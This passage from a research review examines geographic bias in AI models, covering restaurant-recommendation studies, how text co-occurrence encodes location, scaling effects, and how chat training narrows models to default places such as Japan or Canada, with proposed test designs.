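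Image models provide a parallel from the same part of the country. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026) had two models generate 150 street views for each US state, each state capital and the prompt "USA". Neighbouring states often produced similar images, so the models had some information about how regions differ. But "USA" mostly produced scenes of large cities. For one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, North Dakota's images were the second furthest from the "USA" images of any state, and Wyoming's were the fifth. North Dakota's distance was 3,207 on the paper's scale for comparing sets of images, compared with 414 for Illinois, the closest state.

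The same model also misrepresented Bismarck and Pierre, the capitals of the two Dakotas, when the prompt named them. The two failures may therefore have different causes. The model may leave the northern plains out of its general picture of the country even though it can depict them, and it may get particular cities there wrong because it hasn't learned what they look like.

### A test with restaurants

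An empty area on the heatmap can mean that a model doesn't know the places there, or that it knows them but doesn't name them. The best attempt to separate the two is a study of restaurants, *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026). Chen, Weng and Moro call the first an epistemic failure, which better information should fix, and the second an allocative failure, which remains even when the model has the information. They asked five chat models for restaurants "near" each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each request included the neighbourhood's coordinates, a radius of 5 km and a description of an invented user.

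The descriptions combined five income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of residence, from local resident to tourist, for a total of 320 profiles. The models returned ten names for each profile at a temperature of 0, so each profile had only one list. In one version of the experiment the models came up with the names themselves, and in the other they chose from a list. The two versions add up to nearly a million requests.

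When the models had to come up with restaurant names, the researchers could not match 31.1% of the distinct names to a real restaurant in the area. The models never named 94.2% of the real restaurants for any user. The newer models did better on both measures, as the table shows.

| Model | Names without a match | Real restaurants never named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
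| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |
| Average of all five models | 31.1% | 94.2% |

The improvement is greater than the last column suggests. The share of real restaurants that the model named at least once almost quadrupled, from 2.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 8.9% with GPT-6 Luna. Web search helped much less. It significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's unmatched names in only two of the five cities, and in three cities the model left out significantly more restaurants when it used search.

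Chen and colleagues treat all unmatched names as inventions, but some may be real. Their main database dates from 2024, and their matching rule excluded restaurants more than about 10 km from the centre of the neighbourhood, so a real restaurant that opened later or was farther away would count as invented. When they repeated the matching with listings from 2026, the same neighbourhoods still had the highest rates of unmatched names. This supports the comparison between neighbourhoods more than it supports the 31.1% figure. Unmatched names were more common where restaurants had fewer visits and online reviews, as one would expect if the models had less information about those places.

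In the second version, the researchers gave the models 100 real restaurants for each neighbourhood, drawn at random from those within 5 km, and told them to choose ten. Unmatched names fell to almost zero, but on average a model still never chose 41.5% of the listed restaurants.

### When only ten can be chosen

Each list includes at most ten of the 100 restaurants, so a restaurant's absence from one list isn't a fault in itself. We still need to ask how many restaurants should be missing from all 320 lists.

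If a model chose ten of the 100 restaurants at random each time, a restaurant would have a 90% chance of being left off any one list. Its chance of being left off all 320 would be 0.9^320, or about two in a quadrillion, so random choice would leave out none. If the model gave every user the same ten, it would leave out 90%. The observed 41.5% is close to the 43% that only eight random lists would leave out, so the 320 lists were much less varied than they could have been.

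In the version without a list, the share of restaurants that a model would never name depends on how many restaurants there are. The 320 answers contain 3,200 names, so most restaurants in a dense area have to be missing. The table gives the share under three rules for different numbers of restaurants.

| Restaurants to choose from | Same ten every time | Random choice | No repeats until all are named |
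|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 53% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 73% | 68% |

With 10,000 restaurants, even a model that named as many as possible would leave out 68%, so the 94.2% figure is partly a result of arithmetic. Chen and colleagues also found that the number of food venues in the area was by far the strongest predictor of the share that a model never named, with a coefficient more than five times as large as any other. But random choice would leave out 94.2% only if there were more than 50,000 restaurants within 5 km, so the models still named fewer different places than random choice would.

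Random choice isn't the right standard for recommendations, because some restaurants are better than others. But quality doesn't seem to explain which ones the models chose. For restaurants on the fixed lists, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of Yelp reviews (on a logarithmic scale) raised the odds that a model chose the restaurant at least once by 39%, while the same increase in average rating raised them by only 2%. All the predictors together explained little of the variation in the choices.

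Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' selectivity is allocative, because it persisted when the models had a verified list of restaurants. But the list contained only names and addresses, not what each restaurant serves, what it costs or whether people like it. A model has good reason to choose a restaurant it has more information about, so part of the 41.5% could come from missing information. Adding a short description of every restaurant to the list would test this.

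The order of the list is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues drew each list once, with a fixed random seed, and don't mention shuffling it between requests. If the order stayed the same and the models tended to pick restaurants near the top, they would rarely pick those near the bottom for any user.

A shared preference for the top of the list might also explain some of the agreement between models. All five left out the same 18.8% of restaurants, although only 2.0% would be missing from all five if each model's omissions were independent of the others'. The models may instead share preferences because they learned from similar text, and the overlap alone can't show which explanation is right. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem in their multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options each time.

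### What carries over to cities

These percentages describe restaurants and don't apply to cities as reference points. The study covered five large cities with dense restaurant scenes, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not hold even for restaurants in smaller cities. A restaurant recommendation also depends on taste and price, which have no equivalent when a model completes "Bismarck is near".

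Lack of space is less likely to explain missing cities than missing restaurants. A dense neighbourhood may have thousands of restaurants, while the answers have room for 3,200 mentions. Bismarck has perhaps 16 small cities within 50 km, and they could appear in any of 500 completions, so if a model never names any of them, lack of space isn't the reason.

The comparison between open questions and a fixed list does carry over. Researchers could give a model a list of all the places within 50 km of Bismarck, in a new random order each time, and ask it to choose one to complete the sentence. If Wilton never appears in open completions but the model chooses it from the list about as often as the baseline predicts, the model had probably failed to recall the name. If the model never chooses Wilton even when the list gives each place's distance and population, the omission is better explained by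 a preference than by a lack of information. That preference isn't necessarily bad, since a reader trying to find Bismarck on a map is more likely to have heard of Mandan than Wilton.

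## How training text makes some places more prominent

If a model completes "Bismarck is near" with Mandan and almost never with Wilton, the most likely reason is its training text. Training adjusts a base model's next-token probabilities to match what came next in that text as closely as possible. If writers continued "Bismarck is near" with Mandan fifty times as often as with Wilton, a well-trained model should do roughly the same. But most cities rarely appear in this exact kind of phrase, so the model must also rely on broader patterns, such as how often each name occurs and which names occur together.

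### Prominence times closeness

Two place names occur together more often if both are common in text, and also if the places are close to each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, express this as

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B) × C(d).

P(A, B) is how often A and B occur within a few words of each other, and P(A) and P(B) are how often each occurs at all. C(d) depends only on the distance d between the places, and for real places it should be highest for close pairs. Dividing both sides by P(A) gives B's share of the words around A:

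P(B | A) = P(B) × C(d).

This is prominence times closeness, as in the similarity choice model, with text frequency as the measure of prominence.

The factor C reflects Tobler's first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant ones. Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, connect this law to the tendency of nearby places' names to appear together in text. Neighbouring cities share roads, employers and storms, so an article about one often mentions another.

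An example with invented numbers shows how prominence can outweigh closeness. Suppose that in a text collection, New York makes up 100 of every million words and Troy makes up one. Around the word "Albany", New York is three times as common as in the whole collection, and nearby Troy is 50 times as common. New York then makes up 300 of every million words around "Albany" and Troy 50, so New York is still six times as common there as Troy.

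Researchers who want to recover locations from text often remove the effect of prominence. One way is to calculate the pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log₂ [P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))],

which is 5.6 for Albany and Troy in the example and 1.6 for Albany and New York. By this measure, Troy is the closer associate. Training a language model doesn't remove prominence, because the model has to predict the words that actually come next. The word "near" shifts the probabilities towards close places, but as the 93-city test found, a weaker preference for frequently mentioned cities remains.

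### A map made from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested how much of the US map they could recover from word patterns alone. They used 50 large cities and samples of three newspapers from 1994 to 1996. Two cities may never share a paragraph in a small sample, so the researchers used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Cities that appear alongside similar words get similar numbers, even if they never appear together.

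Louwerse and Zwaan used multidimensional scaling to turn these similarities into a map. Positions on the map correlated with the real ones at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. They then repeated the test, replacing latent semantic analysis with counts of how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, so the result doesn't depend on newspapers or on one statistical method.

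Such word counts contain real but weak information about location. By comparison, when 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, their average positions correlated at more than 0.8 with the true latitudes and longitudes.

Recchia and Louwerse later used similar data and raised the correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers by changing settings such as the minimum article length. They also estimated the location of each of the 50 cities from the known positions of other US places. For each city, they took the places with the highest PMI in web text, discarded outliers and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlation with the true positions was 0.78 to 0.91, depending on how many places they used.

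The number of times a city's name appeared correlated with its population at about 0.84 in the two New York papers and 0.61 in the *Los Angeles Times*. New York and Los Angeles strongly affect these figures because they are so much larger than the other cities. The correlation may be lower in the *Los Angeles Times* because it reported more on smaller cities nearby. If so, a city's prominence depends on where the text comes from as well as on the city's population.

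Rarely mentioned cities were harder to locate. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.49 for the least mentioned group, which included most of the cities, and 0.41 to 0.66 for the most mentioned. This is weak evidence because the most mentioned groups contained only five to seven cities. If the pattern holds generally, a model is less likely to name places that writers rarely mention and also has less information about where they are.

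### Do newer models learn the same pattern?

Karkada and colleagues tested their formula on the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated what the main patterns in a model's internal representations of the states should look like if, after adjusting for how often each name appears, how often two states are mentioned together depended only on the distance between them. The predictions resembled the patterns in word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) they had trained on Wikipedia, and those in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers compared the patterns by eye, so the resemblance supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

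A model may learn that two places are near each other even if its training text never mentions them together. When Karkada and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrences between months from their statistics, the months' word vectors still formed a circle, because words like "ski" occur more often with some months than others. They expect the same for places, since many words have regional associations. But *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that older word-vector methods needed direct co-occurrence to recover maps, so the test with months doesn't settle the question for places.

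In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) identified some of the words that indicate a place's location. The word vectors for places further east were more similar to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for places further west were more similar to those for words such as "ucla" and "purdue". Simple word vectors accounted for about half the variation in the coordinates of thousands of places worldwide. Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, accounted for 88%, but its advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

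These predictions came from applying a simple linear formula to the model's internal activity, and such a formula can miss information the model can use. For instance, LLaMA's stated distances between US cities were much more accurate than the predictions. Still, a good world map recovered from a model is not evidence that the model can identify which small town is closest to Albany.

Some of the error in the simple word vectors came from shared names. A vector for "Troy" combines the ancient city with the Troys in New York and Michigan. Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep places with the same name apart. These explained 79% of the variation, compared with 61% to 66% for ordinary word vectors from the same source.

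### How unevenly text covers places

Common Crawl is an archive of web pages from which developers make many training collections. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 18.7% of the archive's documents contain a street address or coordinates, a figure that later papers repeat. It estimates that 16.1% contain addresses and 7.0% contain coordinates. The researchers sampled 119,700 documents from releases in 2019, 2021 and 2024, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find the addresses and coordinates, and reviewed its answers by hand.

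This share counts only web pages that contain an address or coordinates. The researchers deliberately excluded less exact references, such as "Albany is near Troy," so the share of pages from which a model could learn something about places is probably much higher.

The figure also doesn't show that coverage is uneven, because Ilyankou and colleagues didn't sort the addresses by location, although Decoupes and Guille cite it beside the statement that urban, prosperous and English-speaking areas are over-represented. Ilyankou and colleagues did find that 46% of the sampled documents were mainly in English. Addresses and coordinates were about as common in English documents as in others, so the imbalance between languages comes from the number of documents, not from how often each one gives a location.

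*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) mainly studied how well models simulate people and whether this changes predictably as models improve. It also counted how often the names of ten large cities per world region appeared in a billion tokens of DCLM, an openly available training collection, excluding ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, which is a city in both India and Pakistan. Simulation quality changed more predictably in regions whose cities appeared more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Frequency may not be the cause, because regions with more text also differ in wealth and language.

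The places that appear most often in a collection depend on the kind of text and on what researchers count. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) examined the locations in cultural content, both in text for the first stage of training and in examples for later training. A few locations dominated both collections, and India, rather than the United States, was the most frequent in each. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites mapping studies in which North America and Western Europe account for a large share of Wikipedia articles with a location.

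All these figures compare countries or world regions. For US cities, the closest equivalents are the correlations between population and text frequency in the newspapers and in Derungs and Purves's web data. Neither correlation shows whether writers mention the northern plains or the Southeast less often than their populations would predict.

### Copying an imbalance or enlarging it

A model can name a city too often because it copies an imbalance in its training text or because it makes that imbalance larger. Dividing the skew into two factors separates these causes:

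completion share / baseline share = (text share / baseline share) × (completion share / text share).

Suppose a baseline of population and distance predicts that a city should make up 2% of the places named after "near". It makes up 6% in the training text and 9% in the completions. The text over-represents the city by a factor of 3, and the model increases this by a factor of 1.5, giving a total skew of 4.5. If the city had also made up 6% of the places in the completions, the model would only have copied the text, but the skew would still be 3.

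The text share must measure the same thing as the completion share. For "near", it should be the share of phrases such as "Albany is near" that continue with each city, combined over the same prompt cities. A city's overall frequency in the text is unsuitable because it doesn't account for distance from the prompt city.

A low temperature or a top-k limit can also increase an imbalance, so researchers who want to know whether the model itself increases the imbalance should sample at a temperature of 1 with no top-k limit.

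Omissions can also come from the training text or from the model itself. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) describes an "erasure set", the countries that a model generates less often than a reference distribution predicts, by at least a chosen factor. If the reference is population, the set includes countries that were already underrepresented in the training text. Using the training text as the reference limits the set to countries that the model underrepresents relative to that text.

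### Favoured countries in GPT-2 and BLOOM

The best-known claim that language models enlarge a geographic imbalance comes from *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2022). They generated text with GPT-2-medium and BLOOM-560m, which each have well under a billion parameters and are now of historical interest.

The researchers first looked for "expert units", parts of a model that respond to a particular country. To find the units for India, for example, they collected 100 news sentences that mentioned the country and 300 that didn't, then ranked units by how well their activity distinguished the two sets. Related countries tended to share expert units. When the researchers drew a network of the strongest similarities, countries from the same region, such as South America or the Indian subcontinent, appeared together, as Tobler's law would suggest.

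The researchers then set one country's expert units to the values expected when a text mentions that country, and gave the model a prompt that named a country, such as "In Colombia,". They generated five sentences for each combination of the 67 countries whose units were set, the 67 countries named in prompts and the five prompt templates, for a total of 112,225 sentences per setting. Finally, they used software to link the people, places and organisations in the sentences to countries.

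The ten most frequent countries had a larger share of the generated text than of the news text in all eight languages tested. About 11.5% of all named entities were from the United States, although each country appeared in only 1.5% of the prompts. Faisal and Anastasopoulos conclude that the models "over-amplify geopolitical favouritism".

The experiment gives good evidence that the models repeatedly named a few prominent countries, even when the prompts treated all countries equally. It gives much weaker evidence that the models amplified an imbalance in their training text, because the researchers compared the output with recent news, which they chose because the models hadn't seen it. Ukraine was among the ten most frequent countries in the news but not in either model's output, probably because the news came after Russia's 2022 invasion and most of the training text came before it.

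The way the researchers selected sentences could also have increased the concentration. For each combination, they used the five sentences with the lowest perplexity, meaning those the model assigned the highest probability. Familiar names probably lower a sentence's perplexity, so this selection may have favoured prominent countries more than ordinary sampling would.

### Do larger models have more uneven maps?

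Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) report in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* that larger models are more geographically biased. They put about 39,500 place names into the question "Where is X in the world?", ran it through a range of models, and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's coordinates from the model's internal activity. Predictions from larger models were more accurate on every continent, but their errors were also more unequal between countries and between continents, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality.

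The usual formula for N places with errors x₁ to x_N is

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σxᵢ),

where the upper sum covers every ordered pair. Godey and colleagues print it without the 2, which would double all the values but not change the trend. A value of 0 means equal errors everywhere.

The coefficient depends on relative differences, so it can rise when every region improves. The table shows this with invented errors for two regions.

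| Model | Well-covered region | Poorly covered region | Difference | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.17 |
| Larger, same difference | 50 | 150 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Larger, smaller difference | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the poorly covered region has gained more in absolute terms and the difference has shrunk, yet the Gini coefficient is the highest of the three. The second row is closer to the results of Godey and colleagues, who saw no significant reduction in the gap between continents. They found that larger models increase the inequality in relative terms, but this doesn't mean that larger models are less accurate about poorly covered places.

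In contrast, they also found that errors tended to be higher further south, but that this link weakened slowly as the models grew.

Unlike Faisal and Anastasopoulos, they had access to part of the text used to train some of the models. Predictions were somewhat better for places in countries whose names occurred more often in that text, while a place's own population made no clear difference. This supports a link between text coverage and accuracy, but it can't show whether the models copied or enlarged an imbalance in how often the text names different places, because the researchers didn't ask the models to name places.

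In a more recent test, Decoupes and Guille compared how well models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters located the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. At 16-bit precision, accuracy generally rose with size up to 32 billion parameters. The largest models ran only in a quantised form, which stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. They located towns no better than 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and sometimes worse.

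Instruction training made location harder to recover from the Llama models' internal activity but made little difference for most of the Mistral and Qwen models. Mistral-Small-24B, a base model, was the most accurate of the models that gave coordinates in words, with an average error of 87 km. Decoupes and Guille didn't compare how evenly the errors were distributed between towns, so their results don't test Godey and colleagues' claim about inequality.

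Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, come closer to measuring which places a model names. In 2025 they gave four models 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in. A model that answered correctly every time would have named each country 20 times. The table compares two of the models, both trained to follow instructions.

| | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
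|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per country, out of 20 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Different countries named | 158 | 125 |
| Correlation of naming with population | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of naming with GDP | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The larger model was less accurate and favoured large, rich economies more, with China and Italy among its most frequent answers. A plausible explanation is that a model names prominent places when it can't work out the answer. If so, weak knowledge can lead a model to name a few countries disproportionately often, even when every country is equally likely to be correct.

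But the larger of these two models also came from a later release, and Stillman and Kruspe ran it in an 8-bit quantised form. The restaurant study by Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend, with newer models naming more places than older ones. Newer models also differ in their training text and methods, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size on which places a model names.

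## Default places in chat models

A chat model asked to name a country may give the same one almost every time. A place that a model gives repeatedly when many answers would do is its default place. Uneven training text helps explain why some places are more likely than others, but a base model trained on such text still gives a variety of answers. The further training that turns it into a chat model can narrow that range to almost a single name.

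### Why training to answer users narrows the choice

A base model learns to match the proportions in its training text, which keeps its answers varied. Training it to answer users usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. "Name a country" has almost 200 correct answers, but each example shows only one. If the examples come from a few writers, or from another model with its own default, the new model can pick up the places they name most often.

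Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Variety earns nothing by itself. If "Troy" scores slightly higher than the alternatives, always answering "Troy" gives the highest average score. To limit such drift, developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The best compromise then gives each answer x a probability proportional to

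p(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where p(x) is its earlier probability, r(x) its score and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose Troy starts at 50%, its score is 0.1 higher than every other city's, and β is 0.05. Troy's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%. With a lead of 0.3, it would rise to 99.8%. Small differences in score can therefore produce a strong default, even if the people or software doing the scoring barely care which city the model names.

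### Japan or Canada

Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Geography According to ChatGPT*, asked GPT-5.1 to name a country in 200 independent queries per wording, at a temperature of 0.3. "Name a country, please." produced Japan 168 times, while "Please name a country." produced Canada 104 times. A third country, Brazil, appeared only occasionally, and only at a temperature of 1.0. The remaining answers at 0.3 must therefore have been Canada 32 times with the first wording and Japan 96 times with the second.

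The low temperature exaggerates this sensitivity to wording. If the service applies temperature in the standard way, raising the ratio of the two countries' counts to the power 0.3 gives the ratio at a temperature of 1. Ignoring Brazil, Japan's share at that temperature would be about 62% with the first wording and 49% with the second, compared with 84% and 48% in the experiment. The wording would still matter, but the two countries' probabilities would be fairly close with either wording.

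Janowicz and colleagues propose a measure of how firmly a model holds to its default, which they call default strength. For a category C with the default c\*, it is proportional to

min{T > 0 : p(i) > δ for some i ≠ c\*}.

Default strength is the lowest temperature T at which some other answer i appears with a frequency above a chosen threshold δ. Calculated as before, Japan's default strength with the first wording is about 0.23 if δ is 10% and 0.36 if δ is 20%. With the second wording, Canada's is only about 0.01 if δ is 10%, so Canada is hardly a default.

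Some defaults are too strong to measure this way. With a lead of 14 points, like those Jang and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the runner-up would need a temperature of about 6.4 to reach 10%, far above the service's limit. Researchers would have to use the model's token probabilities instead, where a service provides them.

Defaults also differ between models. GPT-4.1 answered Brazil in 190 of 200 cases, while GPT-5 mostly answered Japan and gave Brazil only 4 times. Janowicz and colleagues argue that text frequency alone doesn't readily explain such differences, or the effect of moving the word "please". This is a good argument that models don't simply return the most common name. The United States almost certainly occurs more often in English text than Japan, Canada or Brazil, yet it was not the main answer in any of these tests. Text frequency could still help narrow the likely answers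 to a few countries, and small differences in wording or training could then determine which one a model gives.

### The same zoo from eleven models

For some categories, different models share a default. *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to name examples of 297 kinds of geographic feature, a task called category production in cognitive psychology. Eight of the models mostly named Paris as a city, ten consistently named the Everglades as a wetland, and all 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo as a zoo. Population doesn't determine the answer, since Paris is not the largest city in the world or even in Europe.

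Shared defaults matter because users can't avoid them by asking a second chatbot. If models also agreed on which towns to name near a city, they would all leave out the same small towns.

Liu and colleagues report in their review that a higher temperature typically made the answers in these categories more diverse, but that newer models did not necessarily give more diverse answers than older ones. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more varied answers than later GPT models. Janowicz and colleagues suggest that this could be a side effect of efforts to reduce invented answers, since a famous place is a safe choice. Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend in their restaurant study. This may be because the models had to give ten names at a time, so they couldn't give only their default answer.

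### The effective number of places

A count of the different places a model names doesn't show how strongly it favours one of them. The table shows two invented distributions of completions for "Fresno is near".

| Model | Clovis | Madera | Selma | Sanger | Visalia | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 4.1 |
| Chat model | 96% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.25 |

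Both models name five places, but the chat model might as well have named one. The effective number of places captures this difference. It is the exponential of the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and D = exp(H),

where pᵢ is the share of answers that name place i. For the chat model, H = −(0.96 × ln 0.96 + 4 × 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.223, so D = 1.25. For the base model, H is 1.415 and D is 4.1. Five equally common places would give exactly 5, and a single place would give 1.

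Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025) applied it to places named by six chat models. Changing the prompt could increase the effective number, and less advanced models sometimes scored higher than leading ones.

For GPT-5.1's answers at a temperature of 0.3, the effective number of countries is 1.6 with the first wording, 2.0 with the second, and 1.9 for all 400 answers pooled. Using both wordings therefore shows that Japan is not the only default, but it adds no new countries.

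### Answers before and after training

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) provide the most direct evidence on where geographic defaults come from. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as which traditional dances exist in a place, but left the place blank and told the model to choose one. They put the questions to eight chat models in 24 languages, then had another model identify the countries in the answers.

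About two-thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five of the eight models referred to Japan most often, and a sixth model referred to Japan and the United States equally often. Even in English, the models referred to Japan more often than to the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028 in 10,560 answers).

To find out when such preferences arise, the researchers tested eight other models, only in English, before and after instruction training. The table gives the averages.

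| Average per model, 1,320 questions | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Different countries or regions named | 116 | 149 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| References to Japan | 148 | 341 |
| References to the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Answers without a usable place | 243 | 13 |

Normalised entropy is entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means that all places are equally common. It fell for seven of the eight models, even though the trained models named more places. It rose slightly for the eighth, Gemma-2-9b.

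Normalised entropy can exaggerate the narrowing, because the maximum rises when a model names more places. If the researchers used the logarithm of the number of places as the maximum, as is usual, their figures imply that the average effective number of places fell from about 33 to 27. It fell for six of the models but rose for both Gemma models. Training therefore usually narrowed the choice, but far less than in the tests that asked only for a country. Different questions also suit different countries, so 1,320 questions produce variety even if a model always gives the same answer to each one.

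The researchers conclude that instruction training sharply increases references to both the United States and Japan. For the United States, this mostly reflects an increase in usable answers. The US share of usable answers fell from about 28% to 26%, while Japan's rose from 14% to 26%.

The comparison is also imperfectly matched because the base models' prompt contained example answers about two countries. The researchers discarded any answer that only repeated one of those examples. When they gave the same prompt to three instruction-trained OLMo models, Japan and the United States still stood out, which suggests the prompt isn't the main cause.

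Judging by the intermediate versions of the OLMo models, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are a more likely source of the narrowing than the later rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, normalised entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and was 0.64 at the end of training. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then partly recovered to 0.71.

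Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions, giving both the same three worked examples, none of them related to any country. The trained models gave American answers to questions in languages other than English more often than the base models did, but they tended to treat countries that share a language, such as Spain and Bolivia, more evenly.

Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both effects to longer answers. A trained model often lists several possibilities, so it mentions smaller countries but also adds the United States. When asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. The increase in the number of valid answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American answers, but at only 0.47 with the improvement among countries sharing a language, a correlation that could be due to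 chance.

These results don't contradict those of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, who told their models to be brief and choose a place. A chat model may name one default place when limited to a single answer and add several others when it can list more.

### Random addresses in Madrid

Fu, Campo-Nazareno and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Streets*, asked six chat models for random addresses in Amsterdam, Madrid, Paris and Rome, 1,000 times for each model and city, in separate requests at a temperature of 1. The prompt told the models to try to give every street the same probability.

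Madrid has about 10,000 streets. A random selection of 1,000, with repeats allowed, would include about 950 different streets, and perhaps one or two would appear three times. The models' most frequent streets each appeared over 200 times, and one appeared over 600 times.

Fame explains only part of this. Only 27.5% of the most frequent streets were also on a list of the cities' most iconic streets, although ChatGPT produced that list, so it is not an independent standard. In Madrid, the way a street's name begins also seems to matter. GPT-4.1 gave a probability of 99.87% to "C", the first token of "Calle", and less than 0.0005% to "Gran", which almost rules out Gran Vía, perhaps the city's most famous street.

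Four of the five streets that Qwen3-8B named most often in Madrid don't exist, according to the city's official list. The mapping software couldn't plot invalid addresses, which partly explains why the model's heatmap of Madrid has so few points.

### Does "near Fresno" leave room for a default?

These tests may be weak evidence about nearness, because any city is a correct answer to "Name a city", whereas "Fresno is near" rules out Paris and Tokyo. The results of Bhandari and colleagues give this objection some support. They found that "near" drew completions towards the prompt city, which makes a single default for all prompt cities unlikely.

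However, a question that names a place can still have many right answers. Thousands of addresses in Madrid would have been correct, but the models mostly chose from a few streets. Image models also had defaults for a named place. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, requested an image of Vienna in 30 separate sessions per model, and the same few landmarks kept appearing. For nearness, models probably have a separate default for each city named in the prompt.

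A local default can be accurate. If a model always completes "Fresno is near" with Clovis, it is always right, because Clovis borders Fresno. Geographic bias depends on whether many prompt cities share the same default.

In a hypothetical example, ten towns surround Fresno. When prompted with each town's name followed by "is near", a base model names Fresno 60% of the time and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining nine towns. Over all ten prompts, Fresno has a naming share of 60% and each town has 4%, which gives an effective number of 4.9. If a chat model always gives the most likely answer, Fresno's share rises to 100%, the effective number falls to 1, and none of the ten towns is named. Every completion is still correct, so the model would pass a test of whether it understands "near" despite the new coverage gap.

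Narrowing could also have the opposite effect. If the closest small town were slightly more likely than Fresno after each prompt, a chat model that always gave the most likely answer would name only small towns. The objection is therefore reasonable about how far away the named cities are, but it doesn't settle which places a model leaves out. That depends on which answer is most likely for each prompt city, which tests with countries and streets can't show.

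### Testing nearness in a chat model

A nearness test for chat models needs several wordings of the question, because Japan may rank first with one wording and Canada with another. For each prompt city, 50 answers to each of ten wordings would be more informative than 500 answers to one. Researchers should report the results for each wording as well as the total, because the total can hide these changes in ranking.

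The paraphrases must also keep the model's answer as the reference point. In "Fresno is near", the answer helps to locate Fresno. "Name a city near Fresno" instead uses Fresno to locate the answer, so following Talmy's account, one would expect smaller places in the answers even from an unbiased model. A suitable paraphrase of the first prompt would be "Complete this sentence with one city: Fresno is near". The second prompt is worth testing too, but separately.

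Each answer should come from a fresh session with any memory feature turned off. In a continuing conversation, earlier answers become part of the prompt, so a model may avoid repeating Clovis or repeat it because it is already there. Answers collected that way don't measure how often a new user would see the name.

Researchers should ask for both one-word answers, which show the default, and open answers, which show which other places the model adds. In open answers, it helps to count the first place separately from the full list. If a model writes "Clovis, Madera and Los Angeles", counting all three names equally would give Los Angeles as much weight as Clovis.

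The effective number also needs to be calculated in two ways, separately for each prompt city and across all the answers together. Suppose two models each give a single answer for each of 93 prompt cities, so both have an effective number of 1 for every prompt city. If one model's answers are spread evenly over 31 cities and the other's over three, their overall effective numbers are 31 and 3.

Finally, the test should run both without tools, to isolate the model, and with them, to show what many users receive. Janowicz and colleagues point out that recent systems often write code or retrieve information instead of relying only on what the model has learned. A system with a map tool could look up coordinates and calculate which city is closest, so its answer would reflect the tool's data and rules as well as the model. Janowicz and colleagues also warn that tools can hide a weakness that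 reappears in later tasks. For instance, a system might find the closest town correctly when asked, but name a famous city when it mentions a nearby place in a story.

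## Effects on people outside the favoured places, and possible remedies

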